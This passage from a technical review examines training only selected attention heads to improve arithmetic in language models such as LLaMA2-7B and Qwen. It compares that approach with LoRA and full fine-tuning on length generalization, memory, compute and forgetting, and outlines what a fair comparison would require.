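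Suppose a search picks head 22. Its query and output blocks have 4,096 × 128 weights each, about 1.05 million in total, and no other head uses them. The key and value matrices have another 1.05 million, but heads 20, 21 and 23 share them, so changing them changes those heads too. To train head 22 alone, one can freeze the keys and values. Training can then change which tokens the head attends to and what it writes using the 128 numbers it gets from each, but not which numbers it extracts.

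Training the shared key and value matrices as well makes the method much less selective. 32 heads scattered at random over the model's 32 layers would fall into about 30 groups, so training would alter about 120 heads. Giving each chosen head its own copy of the keys and values would avoid this, but it would use up some of the memory that grouping saves.

Mistral-7B also has 32 query heads that share 8 key-value heads. Zhang and colleagues found key heads in its middle layers but reported training results only for LLaMA2. Constructive Circuit Amplification selects the shared key-value heads separately from the query heads.

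### Heads that appear during later training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used EAP-IG to look for heads that become important only after a model learns to write out long solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Every 100 updates, the researchers extracted a circuit on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and counted the heads that were not in the original model's circuit.

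Supervised fine-tuning added many heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half of them appeared within the first 100 updates, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added far fewer. Heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and the final set overlapped little with the one from supervised fine-tuning. The difference was less clear in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO also brought in many heads later in training. Most of the new heads in that model were in early and middle layers.

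If these heads are important, a list made before supervised fine-tuning would miss many that ordinary training would use. For GRPO, a short list might be enough, but the right list would change during training. Prakash and colleagues' study of the box task was more encouraging, since the original heads still accounted for most of the model's performance after training.

The evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is mixed. Park and colleagues found them by comparing the opening words of the trained model's answers ("Okay, so I have this problem") with those of the original model, so some of the heads may only reflect a new way of starting an answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a larger model's solutions, disabling a few new heads lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6%, a drop of about one problem in 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling new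 heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Scaling the output of the heads also gave odd results. In the original model, multiplying the output of one group of GRPO heads by 1.3 raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 60, but halving their output raised it to 63. If the heads simply helped with these problems, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

Park and colleagues trained whole models, so they didn't test whether training only the new heads would work. Experiments that train only selected heads on arithmetic don't appear to have used reinforcement learning or started from a model that already writes long solutions.

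Heads found in one model can help choose training data for another. *CircuitSeer* (2025) located heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct that mattered for mathematical reasoning, then favored training problems where those heads focused on a few tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 33.4% on nine mathematics benchmarks after training on problems chosen this way, compared with 31.1% after training on randomly chosen problems.

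### Single digits and three-digit tokens

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects what a search measures. LLaMA2 answers "226 + 158 =" one digit at a time, writing 3, then 8, then 4. The 3 depends on whether the lower digits carry into the hundreds, but the 4 depends only on the 6 and the 8. A search that measures the logit of the 4 will therefore favor heads that fetch the last digit of each operand, and Zhang and colleagues' prompts always stopped just before the last digit of the answer.

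Llama 3 writes 384 as a single token, so it has to compute all three digits in one pass. A head that attends to "226" can also fetch the whole operand at once. The ranking of heads for the same question can therefore differ between the two models, even if both calculate in a similar way afterwards.

There is some evidence that models process the digits of a number separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which read a three-digit number as one token, and in Gemma 2 9B, which reads single digits. In one test, they ran "347 + 231" but gave the units neurons the activity they had shown on "261 + 512". The answer changed from 578 to 573, which combines the first two digits of 578 with the last digit of 773, the second sum. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly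 the expected mixture in 51% of additions for the units neurons, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

This partly addresses Nikankin and colleagues' concern that their account of Llama3-8B might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time. But Baeumel and colleagues studied neurons rather than attention heads, and on average about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer they examined in Llama3-8B belonged to one of their three groups.

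Longer numbers cause another problem for Llama 3, which splits them into groups of up to three digits starting from the left. The number 1234 becomes "123" and "4", so in "1234 + 567" the ones digit 4 is its own token, while the ones digit 7 is part of "567". A head that has learned to match up three-digit operands can't process these numbers in the same way.

### Sums longer than the training examples

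If a model does arithmetic with many narrow rules, training is likely to improve only the kinds of sums in the training data. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to simple rules of this kind. A neuron that favors answers between 150 and 180 does not help with a sum that comes to 1,165. But some rules apply to numbers of any size, such as one that responds when an operand is even. A head that copies operands more cleanly could also help many neurons at once.

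In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned several models on addition and tested them on longer operands. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest operands in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
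| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, columns marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The drop is too steep to come from the extra chances to make a mistake. If Llama-3.2-1B correctly answers 94% of sums with up to 15 digits, one more token at the same error rate should lower its accuracy by one or two percentage points.

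In the fourth row, the researchers gave the model an explicit signal for each digit's column, and accuracy on slightly longer sums rose from zero to 73%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from difficulty lining up the digits. Attention heads determine which digits the model uses, so this result is a reason to think they matter for handling longer sums. But ordinary fine-tuning could also have changed those heads, and it didn't solve the problem.

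A related test suggests that the model has difficulties beyond fetching operands. Barman and colleagues examined the vector at the answer position of the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. They could read the last digit of the two operands from it 87% and 98% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 13% of the time. Extra training signals raised the figure for the sum to 85%, yet accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed. The original 13% may be partly harmless, because the model writes the leading digits first and doesn't need the last digit yet.

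Other work also finds that models need help to handle numbers longer than those in training. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that models trained only on addition with reversed digits struggled with longer sums, but did much better when also trained on longer versions of related tasks, such as adding digits without carrying. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), earlier methods such as reversed digits and better position signals had let transformers handle operands two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

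The important components may also change with the length of the numbers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B uses different circuits to add numbers of different lengths, and that its accuracy falls steeply at around six digits. In Llama-7B, removing the top heads reduced accuracy by similar amounts on sums with one, two and three digits, so the same heads may handle short numbers but not long ones.

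None of the head-restricted experiments trained a model on short operands and tested it on longer ones. CircuitLoRA has results for larger numbers, but each of those models was trained and tested on the same range.

### Mixed expressions

Li and colleagues studied expressions that combine several operations, such as (8 − 3) + (6 − 2), which the model had to answer without writing any steps. They searched for important heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a version of EAP-IG that scores each token position separately.

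Different operations used different heads. Head 32.17 carries operands to the last position in additions and subtractions but has no effect, or a harmful one, in multiplications and divisions. Head 16.17 connects operators with operands inside the expression and matters mainly for multiplication. Zhang and colleagues patched heads only at the last position, so they would miss a head like 16.17. A list of heads based on one operation may also be unreliable for an expression that mixes several.

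Li and colleagues trained the models on about 10,700 expressions with two or three operations and tested them on expressions with four to seven. Every operand, intermediate result and answer was between 0 and 9, so guessing would get about 10% right. The scores below are averages over three runs. They match those given elsewhere in the paper for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the scores are presumably for that model.

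| Training | 4 operations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| Full, learning rate 0.00005 | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| Full, learning rate 0.00001 | 73% | 52% | 33% | 25% |
| Precise SFT | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| CEDF | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

Precise SFT did better than full fine-tuning on all four tests at the higher learning rate, but at the lower rate full fine-tuning scored a point higher on the two longest kinds of expression. The advantage of training selected heads is clear only for four operations, and perhaps five.

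CEDF, which stands for Causal Effect Driven Fine-tuning, is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains heads and MLP layers at different rates depending on their importance:

$$\text{rate}_g = \text{rate}_0 \times \frac{s_g - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_g$ is the importance score of component $g$. A component whose score is a tenth of the way from the lowest to the highest trains at a tenth of the full rate. CEDF also beat full fine-tuning in four other Qwen and Llama models, by 4 to 19 points on expressions with four operations. Its lead can't come simply from a lower average learning rate, because full fine-tuning still scored worse when its rate was lowered.

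The gain could still come from giving components unequal learning rates, regardless of which components get the high ones. Shuffling the scores among the components would test this, but Li and colleagues report no such run, and no run of Precise SFT with random heads. They also don't explain how they trained individual heads in a model where, if it was Qwen2.5-1.5B, six query heads share each key-value head. The experiment shows that a gain can carry over to longer expressions, but its numbers are too small to show whether the gain carries over to larger operands.

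### Writing out the steps

A model that immediately answers (8 − 3) + (6 − 2) has to calculate 5, 4 and 9 in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes "8 − 3 = 5" and "6 − 2 = 4", each pass needs at most one calculation, and the last step only has to fetch the 5 and the 4 from the text and add them.

Li and colleagues could partly follow the single-pass version inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They copied the vector at the last position into a run on an expression made of zeros and checked which number the model produced. For this type of expression, the two differences mostly appeared around layer 33 and the final answer from about layer 36. After they knocked out 32 heads that feed the MLP in layer 36, they could recover the final answer only 21% of the time, down from 81%, but they could still read the two differences. When the model writes out the steps, it doesn't have to fit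 this sequence into one pass, so heads that find recently written numbers may become more important than heads that support the late layers.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for the heads involved in chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve 32 SVAMP problems with and without written steps. For each token of the written reasoning, they copied one head's output into the direct-answer run, just after "The answer is", and measured whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it made with written steps.

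They grouped the tokens by part of speech and kept the three most effective heads for each group. Copying a single head made no meaningful difference, but copying the selected heads together did. The researchers then set the selected heads to zero and tested the model with three kinds of prompt:

| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
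| Selected heads | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Random heads | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

Attention heads found through written reasoning also seem to matter for bare equations. Without them, the model solved 3 of the 32 equations instead of 11, while removing random heads made no difference. For direct answers, removing the selected heads and removing random heads gave scores only one problem apart. Some of the damage has little to do with arithmetic, since the model sometimes left out the phrase that introduces its answer or confused the worked example with the question. Training such heads could change how a model presents its answers as well as how it calculates.

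Dura and colleagues warn that always keeping three heads per group may leave out part of the calculation circuit, and they didn't try other numbers. Precise SFT also uses a fixed number of heads. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 because the GSM8K score stopped rising there, but bare sums might need fewer heads and direct answers to word problems might need more. Dura and colleagues suggest adapters restricted to the selected heads as future work, once it is known which heads calculate and which do something else. None of the head-restricted experiments trained heads with one kind of prompt and then tested the model with all three kinds.

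## Head-restricted training compared with LoRA

Like head-restricted training, LoRA trains about 1% of a model's weights, but it doesn't require a search for important heads. Nobody seems to have compared it with training arithmetic heads on the same data and number of trainable weights. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging for training attention alone. LoRA usually learns more when it adapts the MLP layers than when it adapts only attention, and it often preserves general abilities well.

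### Two ways to use 67 million weights

In LLaMA2-7B, the two methods can have exactly the same number of trainable weights. Each head has a block of 4,096 × 128 weights in each of four matrices, so 32 heads have

$$32 \times 4 \times 4{,}096 \times 128 = 67{,}108{,}864$$

A rank-64 LoRA correction has 2 × 4,096 × 64 weights. Using one on all four attention matrices in all 32 layers gives

$$32 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 64 = 67{,}108{,}864$$

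The totals match because a rank-64 correction has as many weights as one head's block. If the 32 chosen heads were in 32 different layers, both methods would train 524,288 weights for each attention matrix. Head training would use them all on one head per layer and leave the layer's other 31 heads unchanged. LoRA could change all 32 heads in each layer, but only in a restricted way. For example, the corrections to every head's query would depend on the same 64 numbers, computed from the token's vector.

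Training a single head is itself a low-rank change. The change to the query matrix is zero outside the head's 128 columns, so one can write it as

$$\Delta W = US$$

where $U$ is a trainable 4,096-by-128 matrix and $S$ is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that puts the columns of $U$ in the right place. Because $S$ uses none of the trainable weights, the change can have a rank of up to 128, twice that of the LoRA correction. Yang and colleagues describe their own method, which trains slices of the original matrices, as a form of LoRA with one factor fixed in this way.

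If LLaMA2 gets sums wrong because a few heads retrieve the operands poorly, head-restricted training can change those heads more freely than LoRA can. But correcting the errors may require small adjustments to hundreds of heads, which only LoRA can make.

### Memory, speed and the search for heads

With the Adam optimizer at full precision, each trainable weight takes 16 bytes: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages. Biderman and colleagues calculate that full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB to store these values. LoRA with 70 million trainable weights needs 15.12 GB if each frozen weight takes 2 bytes. By the same calculation, training 67 million head weights needs 15.07 GB, so the two methods use almost the same amount of memory. These figures exclude the intermediate results that training also stores, which grow with the batch size.

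Head training needs this little memory only if the software stores gradients just for the chosen heads. If it unfreezes whole matrices and masks the gradients, training heads spread over 16 layers would require optimizer data for 1.07 billion weights and raise total memory to about 31 GB.

Head training and LoRA also need similar amounts of computation. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), a set of experiments on when LoRA can match full fine-tuning, counts the multiplications per token for each $N \times N$ matrix. Full fine-tuning takes $3N^2$: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back and $N^2$ to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA at rank $R$ avoids most of the weight-gradient computation and takes $2N^2 + 6NR$. Training one head's block takes $2N^2 + 128N$. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $R = 64$, LoRA needs 70% of the computation of full fine-tuning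 and head training needs 68%. Head training can save more by stopping the gradient computation at the layer of the lowest chosen head, but LoRA can do the same if its adapters start at that layer.

Actual training speed depends heavily on the software. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning, using a standard library they had not optimized. Yang and colleagues' method used about 10% less time and memory than LoRA.

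Neither method slows the finished model, because head training changes the original weights directly and LoRA's correction can be added to them. LoRA is convenient for serving many versions of a model, since one server can hold one copy of the model and many small adapters. A trained head can also be stored as a difference from the original. In Yang and colleagues' tests, storing slices of the weights this way made parallel serving up to 22% faster than with LoRA.

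Yang and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B separately on common sense and on arithmetic, then merged the two sets of changes. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 5.6 points with LoRA, 4.3 with non-overlapping slices, and 7.4 with overlapping slices. Merging two head-trained models might therefore work badly if both tasks depend on the same heads.

Searching for heads takes extra compute. Path patching takes one run per head for each pair of prompts, so testing 1,024 heads on 1,000 pairs takes about a million runs, although the prompts are short and the runs need no gradients. Gradient-based searches can take much less compute. Sehanobish and Lovering scored every entry in LoRA's $B$ matrices in under ten seconds, using less than 0.5% of the compute needed for training. With ten examples, they found more than 90% of the top entries that they found with 100. It is unclear whether such a quick method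 would choose arithmetic heads as well as path patching does.

### Attention adapters and MLP adapters

Hu and colleagues first used LoRA only on attention matrices, but later experiments suggest that it usually works better on MLP layers. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, searching for the best learning rate for each placement. Rank-256 attention adapters reached a higher loss than rank-128 MLP adapters, even though they had slightly more weights (0.25 billion versus 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit. MLP adapters also did better on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on MATH. Biderman and colleagues had already found the same advantage for MLP adapters when training on programming data.

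*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how much information adapters can store. An MLP adapter with 415,000 weights stored 2.27 bits per weight, while an attention adapter with 406,000 stored 0.53. At three times the learning rate, the MLP adapter still stored about as much, but the attention adapter stored nothing. This may be because an MLP adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, whereas an attention adapter works through attention weights and averages over earlier positions.

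Limited capacity probably didn't hold back Precise SFT. Its training set contained roughly 10,000 worked solutions, or perhaps one to two million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a typical dataset contains about one bit of information per token. At 0.53 bits per weight, 67 million weights could store about 36 million bits, far more than the solutions contain. But Thinking Machines Lab also found that models learned more slowly with attention-only training even on very small datasets, so it can have a disadvantage besides limited capacity.

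These experiments put adapters on the attention matrices of every layer, so they don't directly show how well training a few whole heads would work. They suggest that MLP adapters would be a stronger alternative to head-restricted training than attention adapters. This seems especially likely for arithmetic, where the MLP layers seem to produce the answer. But training every MLP layer along with the 32 heads in the Precise SFT experiment raised the GSM8K score only slightly, though the single learning rate used may not have suited the larger set of weights.

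Training attention can also change what frozen MLP layers do. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) studies models with adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. The researchers intervened on the output of each attention and MLP block and measured how far the predictions shifted. The MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, even though they had no adapters. This fits the evidence from Llama-7B, where adapters in early attention layers made late MLP neurons more active.

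Some evidence suggests that the best place for an adapter depends more on the model than on the task. In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a gradient each possible adapter would receive at the start of training. One MLP matrix stood out in each model, in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was the same matrix whether the training data was mathematics, code or general instructions.

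They then trained a single adapter on that matrix, with 0.7% as many trainable weights as ordinary LoRA. After training on general instructions, the Llama model averaged 61.8 on six tests, including GSM8K, with this adapter and 58.2 with ordinary LoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is low for LoRA, so ordinary LoRA might have done better with more tuning. If one matrix is the best place to train for every task, a search specific to arithmetic is less useful.

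### Selected parts against LoRA

Yang and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with random slices is the closest to a fair test on arithmetic, because the two methods had similar numbers of trainable weights and separately tuned settings. The random slices beat LoRA in four Llama models, by 0.4 to 2.4 points averaged over seven arithmetic tests. But in Llama3-8B, where the lead was largest, the slices contained only MLP weights, because heads that share keys and values made selection awkward.

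Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which MLP channels to train in Llama3-8B. Training the least active channels gave an average of 80.0, compared with 79.6 for random ones, while training those with the largest gradients did worse than random. They suggest that training can add new knowledge to inactive channels without disturbing what the model already knows. Precise SFT takes the opposite approach and trains the heads that arithmetic already uses most. The 0.4-point difference is weak evidence, but it would be easy to test the idea on attention heads with a separate run that trains the 32 lowest-ranked ones.

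*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) also matched the number of trainable weights to LoRA's, at a rank of about 128, and tested LLaMA2-7B on seven arithmetic tasks. Its main method, LIFT, chooses weights individually. A variant that chooses them in 4-by-4 blocks did about as well as LIFT and beat both full fine-tuning and choosing weights by their size or gradient. The blocks don't correspond to heads, so the result again supports selective training in general more than selecting arithmetic heads.

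In robotics, training only selected attention heads has outperformed LoRA. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads*, worked with models that predict both video and a robot's actions. They found some heads that attend to the next object to grasp or the next place to release one, and others that follow movement. They trained 24 of the grasp-and-release heads and 48 action heads that read from the movement heads, together 1.1% of the model. On six simulated tasks that were not in the training data, the robot succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for LoRA and 57.9% for full fine-tuning. The standard deviation over three seeds was about two points for both LoRA and the selected heads. On a second model, training selected heads beat LoRA by 4.1 points.

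### Forgetting

Precise SFT left general scores almost unchanged, while full fine-tuning lowered them by about five points. LoRA would be a more demanding comparison because it also trains few weights and usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. If LoRA matched Precise SFT's gain on GSM8K and kept MMLU near 46, the general scores would not justify the extra step of identifying arithmetic heads. LoRA mostly preserved general abilities in the Constructive Circuit Amplification experiments.

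However, LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning can be small in mathematics. The table shows more of Biderman and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics, with learning rates tuned for each method. The last column gives the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

| Method | Passes over the data | GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank 16 | 4 | 58.0% | 61.6% |
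| LoRA rank 64 | 4 | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRA rank 256 | 4 | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 4 | 64.2% | 59.0% |

After four passes each, LoRA at every rank had both learned and forgotten less than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning for only two passes matched rank-256 LoRA's general score and scored slightly higher on GSM8K. Biderman and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning seemed to offer the better trade-off for mathematics, and LoRA for programming. The comparison should therefore also include a well-tuned full fine-tuning run that is stopped early.

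Later work shows that a model can forget less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even when it learns as much. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks. Both methods reached the same accuracy, and the model forgot less with LoRA on all six tasks. With a high learning rate, though, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. The model also lost earlier skills faster with LoRA when it learned six tasks one after another.

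Shuttleworth and colleagues trace much of this forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in a trained weight matrix that resemble none of the directions in the original. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among their strongest directions. Finding intruders only requires comparing weights, so one could look for them in a head-trained model without further training.

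*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead reduces forgetting during training by penalizing changes that would disturb existing knowledge. In its experiments, ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial amount of general ability. The penalty reduced that drop by roughly 4 percentage points, although a stronger penalty also slowed learning. Someone who mainly wants to preserve general ability could use such a penalty without searching for heads.

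### Very small datasets

Scaling the outputs of attention heads has a clear advantage over LoRA when there are only a few training examples, at least in text classification. Oikarinen and colleagues train one number per head, $\beta$, and multiply the head's output by $1 + \beta$. They can then merge these factors into the output matrices, so the finished model runs at its original speed. They tested this on six datasets, for tasks such as detecting phishing links and classifying news. The table gives accuracy averaged over the datasets and four models, with ten random choices of training examples.

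| Training examples | One number per head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.95% | 68.27% |
| 20 | 77.69% | 73.62% |
| 50 | 81.34% | 80.70% |
| 100 | 82.68% | 83.05% |

Even at rank 1, the LoRA adapters had 479,232 trainable weights in Qwen3-8B, compared with 1,152 for head-restricted training. With ten examples, LoRA probably fits their accidental features, but by 100 examples it has caught up with head-restricted training.

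None of these tasks is arithmetic, and Precise SFT is unlikely to share the advantage because it trains 67 million weights, far more than the LoRA adapters here, and used thousands of examples. Learning one number per head might still be worth trying on arithmetic. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter improved small models' arithmetic by setting heads to zero, a crude version of this method that amounts to choosing $\beta = -1$ for those heads.

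### What a fair comparison would need

To compare head training with LoRA on arithmetic, researchers would need to:

- train both on the same problems and solutions, with the same loss
- give both the same number of trainable weights
- tune the learning rate separately for each method, on problems kept apart from the test
- repeat each run with several seeds
- compare general scores at the same level of mathematical improvement

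The comparison between Constructive Circuit Amplification and LoRA fails the first condition because the two methods used different data and losses. For LLaMA2-7B, LoRA can meet the second condition, at about 67 million trainable weights, with rank 64 on the attention matrices, rank 46 on the MLP matrices or rank 27 on both. Testing all three would keep head-restricted training from winning only because LoRA was applied to poorly chosen matrices. Researchers would also need to train randomly chosen heads, a control missing from the Precise SFT experiments.

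The choice of learning rate can easily decide the result of the comparison. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Rate Matters* that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA and its variants used a fixed learning rate. When they tuned ten of these methods on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores were within 0.84 points of each other, although some methods needed a rate ten times as high as others. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under 100 updates. Running LoRA at the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ used for Precise SFT would therefore put it at a serious disadvantage.

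The last condition matters because a method can preserve general ability by learning little. Training 32 heads brought LLaMA2-7B to 27.4 on GSM8K with an MMLU score of 46.4. A fair comparison uses LoRA's MMLU score when LoRA also reaches 27.4 on GSM8K, even if LoRA later reaches 35 and forgets more. Researchers could make this comparison by testing both models at regular points during training.

No published experiment on arithmetic heads appears to meet all these conditions, though the training would take little compute. Training the arithmetic heads, random heads and three versions of LoRA, each with four learning rates and three seeds, would require 60 runs. If each run took about as long as the original Precise SFT run, all 60 would take around six hours on eight GPUs.
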